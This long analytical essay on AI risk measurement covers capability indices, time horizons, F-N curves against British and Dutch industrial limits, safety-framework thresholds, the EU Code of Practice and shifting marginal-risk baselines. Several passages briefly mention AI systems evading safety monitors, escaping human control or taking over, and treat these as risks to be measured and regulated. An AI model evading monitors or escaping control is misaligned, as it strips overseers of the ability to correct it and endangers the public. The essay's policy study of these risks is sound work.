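expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(-α(C - D)))

If α is 1, a model that scores 50% has a capability equal to the test's difficulty. A score of 88% means its capability is two units above the difficulty, and a score of 27% means it is one unit below. If the tests that different models have taken overlap enough, a computer can find the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores. The fitted values of C make it possible to compare two models that never took the same test.

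By convention, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the scale and GPT-5 scores 150. The index used nearly 40 tests at launch, but its estimates still have wide margins of error. The 90% range for GPT-5.2 runs from 149 to 157, which covers the scores of most other leading models of late 2025.

The index is a broad measure, so it suits questions about the pace of AI progress, such as the proposed threshold for automated research. But somebody has to keep adding hard tests, and the choice of tests affects the result. Developers can also train for the kinds of question it contains. Anthropic's version uses hundreds of tests, most of them internal. Its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, a page of online notes. Outsiders can't check a score that depends on private tests, which is one reason Kaplan wants auditors inside the companies.

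The index and the time horizon seem to show similar rates of progress. According to Epoch AI, a gain of five points on the index corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index was launched. Ivanov cites an Epoch estimate that the best score rises by 16.6 points a year. At five points per doubling, that implies a doubling every 3.6 months, the same as METR's figure.

### Why the units may not be equal

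The researcher Gregory Lewis argued in August 2026 that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units. On a thermometer, one more degree is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale. Claims about how fast AI is improving, or whether progress has sped up, require a scale with equal units.

Lewis's argument depends on the difference between a score and the thing people care about. A stopwatch measures a footballer's running speed very well, but a player who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at football. Such a loosely related measure can still be used to rank players, since faster players tend to be better, other things being equal, but not to say how much better one player is than another.

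Lewis compares perplexity to reaction time in people, which has exact units and some connection with intelligence, though nobody thinks that reacting twice as fast makes a person twice as clever. He also notes that the time horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If minutes were units of capability, that one update would have added more than all previous AI research combined. On a logarithmic scale, it is only 1.3 doublings. Epoch AI uses logarithms for time-horizon trends because they make progress look roughly linear. Lewis thinks either scale is defensible. The time people need may rise exponentially as tasks get harder, which would favour logarithms, but the number of minutes may also be what matters in practice.

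Epoch AI describes its index as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not change linearly with the index. Lewis replies that the equal spacing comes from the S-shaped curve assumed in the formula, and that real tests may not all follow that curve.

Lewis also worries about changes in the tests. Epoch AI found that growth in the best index score sped up by 90% in April 2024, and growth in the time horizon by 40% that October. Newer tests focus more on reasoning and separate similar models more sharply, so steady progress could look like an acceleration on both measures. Lewis calls the evidence for this explanation far from conclusive. If it is correct, the agreement between the two measures supports each of them less than it seems to.

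The objection affects the threshold for automated research that Anterola and colleagues propose. If each index point above 145 represented half as much real progress as an earlier point, Anthropic's progress up to Mythos Preview would be about 1.3 times as fast as the earlier trend, rather than 2.7 times. A limit at a fixed score would not have this problem, because it only requires knowing which models score above it.

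### Three invented models

Suppose that researchers have estimated the yearly rate of AI-related events with 50 or more deaths for each of three models.

| Model | Time horizon | Index score | Events per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 hours | 140 | 1 in 100,000 |
| B | 4 hours | 145 | 2 in 100,000 |
| C | 8 hours | 150 | 4 in 100,000 |

The risk forms a straight line when plotted against hours, rising by 0.5 in 100,000 for each extra hour, and an exponential curve when plotted against the index, doubling every five points.

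Many uses of a risk curve don't depend on the numbers assigned to capability levels. A regulator who knows the risk of models A, B and C can attach a curve to each name and require safeguards for B and anything more capable. Renaming the levels 1, 2 and 3, or 1, 10 and 500, would change nothing if the order stayed the same. Forecasts by date are also unaffected, because they use only the risk at each level and the probability of reaching it.

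The scale matters when an analyst extrapolates to a model more capable than C. An analyst who works with hours will probably extend the straight line. One who works with the index could extend the exponential curve, which gives the same answer, but could also fit a straight line to the three estimates. The best-fitting line misses them by no more than 17%, and the uncertainty in real estimates is far larger, so they give little reason to reject the line. Righetti's baseline estimate for epidemics, for example, had a 70-fold range.

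The table extends both fits, assuming that five index points continue to equal one doubling of the horizon and that the index rises by 16.6 points a year. It uses the British limit of 1 in 5,000 as a marker.

| Fit | Rate at an index score of 160 (32 hours) | Score at which the rate reaches 1 in 5,000 | Time after model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in hours, or doubling every five points | 16 in 100,000 | 162 | 8 months |
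| Straight line in index points | 7 in 100,000 | 204 | 3.2 years |

The two fits describe the tested models almost equally well, but their crossing points are more than two and a half years apart. More data on A, B and C would help only if it were precise enough to detect the small misses. Testing a more capable model would help much more, because the two predictions diverge quickly beyond C.

The relationship between the measures may also change. If the next model scored 160 on the index but had a horizon of 64 hours instead of 32, the line in hours would predict a risk of 32 in 100,000, while the exponential curve in index points would predict 16 in 100,000. An analyst would then need to know which measure is more closely connected to the harm, which can't be determined from either scale.

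Risk per unit of capability has the same weakness. The rate rises by 0.2 in 100,000 per index point from model A to model B and by 0.4 from model B to model C, but the rise per hour is the same for both steps. A rule that allowed the same step risk for each unit of capability would therefore be stricter or looser at the frontier depending on whether capability was measured in index points or hours. A regulator can avoid this by setting a limit for a specific move, such as from model B to model C.

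### One index or several

A single index of general ability may not rank models by how dangerous they are. The o3 model matched top virologists on a written test, while novices in a laboratory trial gained little from the leading models of mid-2025. Cybench and BountyBench measure cybersecurity skills, which have little to do with growing a virus. A single index would still be simpler, and it has some justification, since models that do well on one test tend to do well on others.

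Loss of control is even harder to index, because it depends on a system's tendencies as well as its capabilities. According to Faisal, Kaplan would replace a single cap on loss with a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica similarly wants more attention to AI's share of development work and to progress in monitoring.

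An analyst could give each kind of risk its own measure and add up the results:

F(N) = F_bio(N | c_bio) + F_cyber(N | c_cyber) + F_control(N | c_control)

With four levels for each measure, this requires 12 curves, while covering every combination of levels would require 64. The 12-curve version assumes that each risk depends only on its own measure, an assumption that could be badly wrong in the worst cases. For example, an AI system that escaped human control would be more dangerous if it could also design a virus.

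The general index is still useful for forecasting. Epoch AI's scores go back to models from before GPT-4, while a specialised test may have only a year or two of results before models saturate it. A forecaster could predict the general index and then estimate what each future score would mean for biology or hacking. The second step adds uncertainty, but it lets the forecaster use the longer record.

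The relevant model may also differ between risks. Misuse risk depends on the most capable system that attackers can use, while loss-of-control risk may depend on a system that a company uses only internally. The lowest loss on Anthropic's curve belongs to an internal system of this kind, so an index of released models would have left it out.

### Tools, reasoning time and access

Any of these measures can go out of date while a model's name stays the same. Many models do better with more time to reason, and Epoch AI scores some of them separately at different settings. GPT-5 mini scored about 142 at medium effort and 144 at high effort. Part of that gap may come from updates to the index, since the two scores come from different sets of results, and another model's score at an unchanged setting differs by about one point between them.

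Users can also connect a model to search engines, specialist software or other models. If new tools doubled model B's horizon from four hours to eight, and its risk followed the same line, B would become as dangerous as C, but its perplexity would not change. A curve labelled only "model B" would then show half the actual risk. The label has to describe the whole system, including its tools, reasoning time and restrictions on users.

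Public weights make this problem worse, because anyone with enough computing power can retrain the model with methods that did not exist when it came out. At Ivanov's figure of 6.9 points a year, an old model would gain roughly 10 points in 18 months if outsiders could apply the latest methods to it as well as developers apply them to new models. Few outsiders have the money or data to do that, so the usual gain is probably smaller.

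A developer can allow for later improvements by testing a model with the best tools available and then adding a margin. In the invented example, a margin of five index points would mean applying C's safeguards to B from the day B is released. The right margin depends on how long the model will be in use. A company that controls access can retest the model every few months and withdraw it if its score has risen too far, but a company that publishes the weights has to choose a margin that allows for improvements for as long as people might use them.

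## Comparing AI curves with fixed industrial criterion lines

Even with an estimate of risk at each level of AI capability, a regulator still has to decide how much risk is too much. For a British chemical plant, an analyst can compare the plant's risk curve with the line F(N) = 0.01/N. The same comparison is easy to make for AI, but it means little unless the estimate and the limit refer to the same thing.

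### Matching the estimate to the limit

Koessler and colleagues point out that a risk threshold has to specify its scope, the period and territory it covers, and whether it limits total risk or only the risk that AI adds. Industrial lines and AI estimates usually differ on several of these points.

The British line applies to one major industrial activity, whereas the forecasts of epidemics and AI catastrophes cover the whole world. If five AI companies were equally responsible for a worldwide risk of 0.3% a year, each would account for 0.06%. A regulator could then compare the line with 0.06% for each company or with 0.3% for the whole industry.

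The unit of time also affects the comparison. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) converts the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours into one per 114,155 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. With 10,000 aircraft always in the air, the same limit would allow one failure about every 11 years. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal to regulate AI through risk budgets, defines risk as the expected harm over a stated time horizon. This definition specifies the period but gives a single expected value rather than an F-N curve.

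The comparison depends heavily on which countries' deaths a regulator counts. About one person in 120 lives in Britain, so an epidemic that killed 100,000 people, spread evenly around the world, would kill about 830 there. The British line allows an event that kills 830 people about once in 83,000 years, and one that kills 100,000 once in 10 million years. A 0.3% annual risk of such an epidemic is therefore 30,000 times the limit if the regulator counts every death, but about 250 times the limit if it counts only deaths in Britain.

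The comparison also requires events of the same type. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* describes societal risk as "large numbers of people being killed in one go", but Righetti's epidemics can last three years and the expert panel's catastrophes can last five. Many of the AI estimates concern deliberate attacks, while the British line is for accidents. Some AI risks cannot be plotted. SaferAI's cyber models measure losses in dollars, and an AI takeover, the subject of the proposed monthly ceiling, has no fixed death toll.

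Total and added risk are the same for a chemical plant, because its accidents could not happen without the plant. They differ for epidemics and cyberattacks, which people can cause without AI. Murray and colleagues therefore first estimate the baseline risk without AI, then the amount AI adds. They note that loss of control has no such baseline, so its total and added risk are the same.

### AI estimates against the British line

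The table compares the earlier estimates with the British line, ignoring most of these mismatches.

| Estimate | Deaths (at least) | Estimated rate per year | British line, per year | Multiple of the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, to 2031 (expert panel) | 50 | up to 3% | 1 in 5,000 | up to 150 |
| Epidemic, no new AI capabilities (Righetti) | 10,000 | 0.15% | 1 in 1 million | 1,500 |
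| Epidemic, AI helps with laboratory work and planning (Righetti) | 10,000 | 1.05% | 1 in 1 million | 10,500 |
| Epidemic, baseline (biology survey) | 100,000 | 0.3% | 1 in 10 million | 30,000 |
| Epidemic, AI matches top virologists (biology survey) | 100,000 | 1.5% | 1 in 10 million | 150,000 |
| AI catastrophe to 2030, slow progress (expert panel) | 800 million | 0.018% | 1 in 80 billion | 14 million |
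| AI catastrophe to 2030, rapid progress (expert panel) | 800 million | 0.22% | 1 in 80 billion | 180 million |

Every estimate is above the line. The survey's estimate is 30,000 times the limit when indexed by date and 150,000 times when indexed by capability, but a regulator who applied the line literally would call the risk intolerable either way. The Dutch line is stricter, and the survey's 0.3% is 30 billion times its limit.

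The multiples also grow with the size of the event, because AI forecasts fall more slowly than 1/N as the death toll N rises. For a curve with a slope of -0.23, like the straight line between the panel's two forecasts, the multiple of the British line grows about sixfold for each tenfold rise in deaths. If such a curve started below the line and rose with capability, it would cross first at the largest death tolls, so a regulator who checked only the 50-death point would notice the crossing late.

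These multiples don't measure how badly AI fails a safety standard. The line is extrapolated from HSE's point at 50 deaths. The epidemic survey's threshold is 2,000 times that size, and the catastrophe threshold is 16 million times. Even within industry, Koessler and colleagues found limits for accidents with 1,000 deaths ranging from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100 billion per year. According to a guide to nuclear risk from ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, limits differ between industries because people accept some risks more readily than others.

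Nobody seems to have published an F-N plot of frontier AI risk by capability or by date. The nearest equivalent may be *The curve of AI death*, a forum post that starts from the observation that many kinds of disaster follow a power law, which is a straight line on an F-N plot. Its writer wanted a more testable approach than betting on human extinction, because anyone who bet on extinction and won couldn't collect the winnings.

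The choice of slope would largely determine what such a plot shows. If events with 50 or more deaths happened at a rate of 3% a year and the slope were -1, events with 800 million or more deaths would happen about once in 500 million years. The expert panel's forecast of 0.07% a year is more than 300,000 times higher. Either the panel expects AI disasters to be far more extreme than that slope implies, or its members are poor judges of very small probabilities.

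### Added risk and global limits

Counting only the risk that AI adds barely changes the result once AI has advanced. In the biology survey, the difference between 1.5% and 0.3% is 1.2 percentage points, or 120,000 times the limit. The true addition is slightly larger, because the 0.3% already includes some chance of more capable AI. Righetti's AI scenario adds 0.9 percentage points, or 9,000 times the limit at 10,000 deaths.

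An AI system can at least pass an added-risk limit, since a system that adds no risk is below any line. But at 100,000 deaths, AI could raise the 0.3% baseline by no more than one part in 30,000. No practical experiment could show that a model met this limit. The laboratory trial with 153 novices could not even rule out that AI doubled their success rate.

A global limit changes the answer more. One way to construct it is to add up the allowances of many industrial sites. TU Delft did the reverse when it reconstructed the Dutch line from a national total.

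| Limit for events with 100,000 or more deaths | Rate per year | Multiple at 0.3% | Multiple at 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site on the British line | 1 in 10 million | 30,000 | 150,000 |
| 1,000 sites | 1 in 10,000 | 30 | 150 |
| 50,000 sites | 1 in 200 | 0.6 | 3 |

With 50,000 sites, the survey's baseline is below the limit and its estimate for more capable AI is above it, so indexing by capability changes whether the risk is within the limit. The same is true for any number of sites between 30,000 and 150,000. However, this calculation assumes that every site could kill 100,000 people and uses its full risk allowance. That is false for nearly all sites, so a realistic total would be much lower.

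Even without AI, global risk would exceed a line set for a single site. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* lists 17 wars, famines and epidemics that each killed at least 1% of humanity in less than a decade. If they all happened within the past 2,500 years, the average rate is about 1 in 150 per year. One per cent of today's population is about 80 million people, and the historical rate is more than 50 million times the rate the British line allows for that many deaths. A global limit for AI therefore has to be a new policy choice rather than one taken from an industrial line.

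### Four rules for one rising curve

Even with a suitable limit, a regulator has to decide which figure to compare with it. The regulator could use the current rate, the average or cumulative risk over a model's life, the capability at which the risk curve crosses the limit, or the forecast date of that crossing.

These rules can give different answers for the same curve. In the earlier invented example, model C scores 150 on a capability index, and its rate of events with 50 or more deaths is 4 in 100,000 per year. The rate doubles every five points and reaches 1 in 5,000, or 20 in 100,000, at a score of 162. Suppose a regulator applies the limit of 1 in 5,000 to each model separately. When model C comes out on 1 January, forecasters expect the best score to rise by 16.6 points a year and reach 162 in September.

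Progress is faster than expected. On 1 April a company finishes model D, which scores 158 and has a rate of 12 in 100,000. The company plans to keep it in service for two years. Over that time, users will develop better tools that raise its effective score by five points a year, so its rate will double every year.

| Rule | Comparison at release | When the company must add safeguards |
|---|---|---|
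| Current rate | 12 in 100,000, against a limit of 20 | Late December |
| Average over two years in service | 26 in 100,000, against a limit of 20 | Before release in April |
| Capability at the crossing point | Score of 158, against a threshold of 162 | Late December, if the company retests the model |
| Forecast date of the crossing | April, against a forecast of September | September |

The average is the strictest rule here, but it can also be the loosest. If the company kept the model in service for only one year, the average would be 17.5 in 100,000 and the model would pass, even though its rate would be above the limit for the last three months. A cumulative limit works the same way. Model D has about a 0.05% chance of an event over two years, which is more than the 0.04% chance from two years at the limit.

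The current rate and the capability threshold give the same date because both use the same curve. The dates will differ if the curve moves and the regulator doesn't recalculate the threshold. Suppose that software companies fix many security flaws in October, which halves the rate at every score. The current rate then reaches the limit a year later, and the score at which it does so rises from 162 to 167. Under the old threshold, the company still has to act in the first December. If the world becomes more dangerous instead, the old threshold will be too high.

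The forecast date does not depend on the model. If model D had scored 164, its rate would have been 28 in 100,000 at release, and the company would still have had until September to add safeguards. If progress had stalled, the rule would have required safeguards for a model well below the limit. Dates are more useful for work that must start before anyone can test the model, such as stockpiling treatments or hiring inspectors.

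A company can't withdraw a model once it has published the weights. If a rule limits only the current rate of risk, the company could release a model that meets the limit now but later exceeds it, with no way to bring the risk back down. For such a release, the only sensible measure is the risk over the model's whole life.

### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

The capability rule is a simple version of Koessler and colleagues' 2024 proposal that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. On a plot of risk against capability, the risk threshold is a horizontal line, and the company sets the capability threshold where the rising risk curve crosses it.

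The second survey by the Forecasting Research Institute has enough points to compare a risk curve with a fixed limit. Its respondents put the yearly risk of a large human-caused outbreak at 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI completed the core laboratory tasks, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. If a government set a limit of 1% a year, straight lines between these points would cross it at a success rate of about 38%. An AI company would then set its capability threshold somewhat lower to leave a margin.

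The crossing point is sensitive to errors in the risk estimate because the curve is shallow. If the true risk were twice as high at every point, the crossing would fall to 15%. If it were half as high, the curve would not reach the limit even at 50%. For model D, where risk doubles every five index points, the same error would move the crossing by only five points. If the government used the British line, the curve would not cross it at all, because the lowest point on the curve is already 30,000 times too high.

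This sensitivity supports Koessler and colleagues' advice that risk thresholds should inform decisions about AI but not determine them. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, suggest two ways to allow for uncertainty in the final test. A developer can check whether the average estimate of uplift is below the threshold, or whether the upper end of its confidence interval is. If the interval includes the threshold, they recommend a larger study.

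The models of mid-2025 pass Righetti's laboratory threshold of 10 percentage points whether the test uses the average or the upper end of the trial's interval, which was about 7. With a threshold of 5 points, they would pass on the average but fail on the upper end. Raman and colleagues also recommend a wide margin for models with public weights, for example a threshold halfway to the level of a human expert.

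AI companies have mostly adopted capability thresholds without first stating a risk limit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, defends this choice in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Citing Koessler and colleagues, it agrees that risk thresholds have the most direct link to harm. But it considers them hard to use for AI, which lacks aviation's historical data and may fail in unprecedented ways.

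*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* proposes that, until full estimates are possible, a company could describe the severity of harm in words, through a scenario, and attach a numerical probability to it. In early 2025, no developer had explicitly set its risk tolerance this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) still found little progress that December. It gave one company 7% for setting a risk tolerance, because the company had only implied one through its capability thresholds. For example, the company's weapons threshold described an AI that could reliably guide a non-expert through making a weapon, but it did not give a maximum probability that somebody would do so.

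Researchers have done more than companies. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) list several later papers, including SaferAI's, that connect capability thresholds to risk through scenarios and numerical tiers. They still consider defining acceptance criteria tied to actual harm an unsolved problem. They argue that capability thresholds tend to show that harm is possible but leave out the outside conditions that affect its likelihood, such as the number and skill of attackers. SaferAI's models include those conditions, but SaferAI does not set a limit for the resulting losses, so there is no criterion line for the risk curve to cross.

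### Tiers and dates in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union asks companies for both capability levels and dates. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI applies to the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". The Code is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission was to gain the power to enforce them a year later.

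A company that signs the Code must define measurable risk tiers for each main systemic risk. The tiers must be based on capabilities, though they can also include risk estimates or a model's tendencies. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The company must also explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and what safeguards each tier would require.

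Under the Code, a company must also estimate when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest capability tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and joint forecasts with other companies, but it must state its assumptions. It must also act, without waiting for a model to reach the next tier, if it can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable.

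The required safety margin covers several of the problems in the example of model D. It has to allow for improvements in capability after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and safeguards that users bypass. The company also has to consider how accurate similar past assessments have been. It must review its whole framework at least every 12 months and look 12 months ahead each time.

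Under the Code, each company decides what level of risk is acceptable and justifies its choice, so the Code does not supply the horizontal line. The company has to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but it may express them as a score such as "moderate" or in a qualitative matrix. Two companies could therefore both comply with tiers that correspond to very different levels of risk, and neither would have to state the yearly frequency of deaths its tiers allow.

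The experts who led the drafting also warned that nobody at the EU's AI Office had the job of tracking frontier developments, and they called for a foresight unit. Without its own forecasts, the office has little to compare the companies' dates with.

### When each model is judged against the last

A capability curve rises in steps, and a company can make each step look small by comparing the new model only with the one before it. Suppose a rule allows any model that raises risk by less than 25%, and ten models in a row each raise it by 20%. Every model passes, but together they multiply the risk by 1.2^10, or about 6.2. If the risk of an event with 50 or more deaths started at 1 in 20,000 per year, a quarter of the British limit, the eighth model would push the risk over that limit. A rule that compared every model with the original baseline would have stopped the second model, since two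 rises of 20% compound to 44%.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* says that developers can measure marginal risk against either a world with only the technology of, say, 2023 or a world that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers often do not make clear which they use. The Frontier Model Forum also acknowledges the problem of a shifting baseline, which it calls "risk creep". But according to its *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a fixed baseline has drawbacks too. It could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and it ignores changes in the world that have nothing to do with AI.

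Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that in October 2025 at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks looked at their competitors as well as their own earlier models. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released an equally capable model without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI had to conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce it, and its safeguards had to stay more protective than the rival's. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its first assessment of a model, but it too could lower its safeguards in response to a rival.

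The argument for these clauses is that a safeguard achieves little if attackers can use another model instead. Williams and colleagues reply that this holds only if attackers know about the other model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Accidents, by contrast, increase with the number of people who use a poorly protected model. For loss of control, a second model with a 1% chance of escape could nearly double the total risk. To apply these clauses, a company would also need to know how capable its rival's model was and how well that model's safeguards worked, and companies find even their own models hard to assess.

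The risk that one developer adds can be smallest when total risk is highest. A comment on the forum post *marginal risk is bs* describes three hypothetical developers, each with an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 99.2%. If one developer stopped, the chance would still be 96%, so each could truthfully say it adds about three percentage points. A limit of five percentage points on added risk would allow all three to continue.

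Public weights can keep a moving baseline from falling back, because nobody can withdraw them. Raman and colleagues warn that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in total risk. The EU Code uses such a baseline in one respect. It exempts a model from the security requirements against theft if its capabilities are inferior to those of a model with public weights. A thief would gain little by stealing such a model, so this exemption is easier to defend than a similar one from safeguards against misuse would be.

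*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) nevertheless recommends comparing open releases with existing tools and private models, on the grounds that copying a cheap and widely available capability adds little risk. It also accepts that a comparison on the release date can't show how much harm the model will do later, after users have modified it, and it proposes fixed triggers for new evaluations.

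Other industries use relative standards without the same drift. European transport regulators apply a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the best existing one. This prevents small increases in risk from accumulating, although total risk can still rise if operators add more trains. The NRC's rules for permanent changes to nuclear plants allow small increases, but an operator seeking a larger one must also keep the plant's total risk below a fixed level. A similar rule for AI would limit both the increase from each model and the total increase since a fixed date.

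### Fixed, adjusted or no limits

A fixed line is the simplest protection against this drift, because a regulator can see the total approach it and companies can't move it by releasing riskier models. But the effect of a fixed limit can change over time. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The experts who led the drafting of the Code expected its strictest obligations to cover about 5 to 15 companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They recommended that the Commission update the threshold so that it still covers only the most advanced models. Updating it this way keeps the number of regulated companies manageable, but it also exempts models that are as dangerous as the ones it originally covered.

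Regulators could instead adjust the limit for benefits. Koessler and colleagues argue that larger benefits can justify accepting more risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, proposes a related test in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. Under this test, any approach whose estimated total risk to society exceeds the expected benefits would be halted.

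A cost-benefit test can lead to a very different conclusion from the British line. In the expert panel's forecasts, rapid progress would prevent nearly as many deaths from three infectious diseases as the minimum number of extra deaths expected from AI catastrophes, even though the catastrophe risk is more than 100 million times what the line allows. But this comparison treats the loss of a tenth of humanity as equivalent to the same number of separate deaths, and it leaves out most other benefits and harms. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis a poor fit for safety decisions with this much uncertainty, partly because it handles hard-to-quantify harms poorly.

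Adjusting for duration helps much less. Suppose a plant on the British line operates for 40 years, and a regulator lets AI use the same total allowance in two years. The yearly limit for 100,000 deaths becomes 20 times looser, but the survey's 0.3% is still 1,500 times too high. A looser temporary limit also makes sense only if the risk will fall afterwards. A reactor operator knows when a pump will be back in service, but nobody knows when, or whether, the risk from advanced AI will decline.

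The main argument against using such lines yet is that the estimates vary widely. In the second biology survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1% a year. This disagreement hardly matters against the British line, because even 0.005% is 500 times the limit, but a line far below all the estimates can't distinguish one model from another. A line among the estimates, such as 0.5%, could distinguish them, but the result would depend on whom the regulator asked. Raman and colleagues still prefer thresholds that are "good, not perfect" to waiting for better data, given how severe the harm could be.

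One compromise is to limit the ratio of the current risk to the risk at a fixed date. In Righetti's model, this ratio is less uncertain than either risk. He and his reviewers estimated increases of three to seven times, all of which would exceed a limit of twice the baseline. In the first biology survey, the estimate for an AI that enabled half of novices to produce influenza virus was about four times the baseline without extra safeguards and 1.3 times with them, so the AI would pass only with the safeguards. Such a limit would prevent gradual drift, but it would mean accepting the starting risk as tolerable without testing whether it is.
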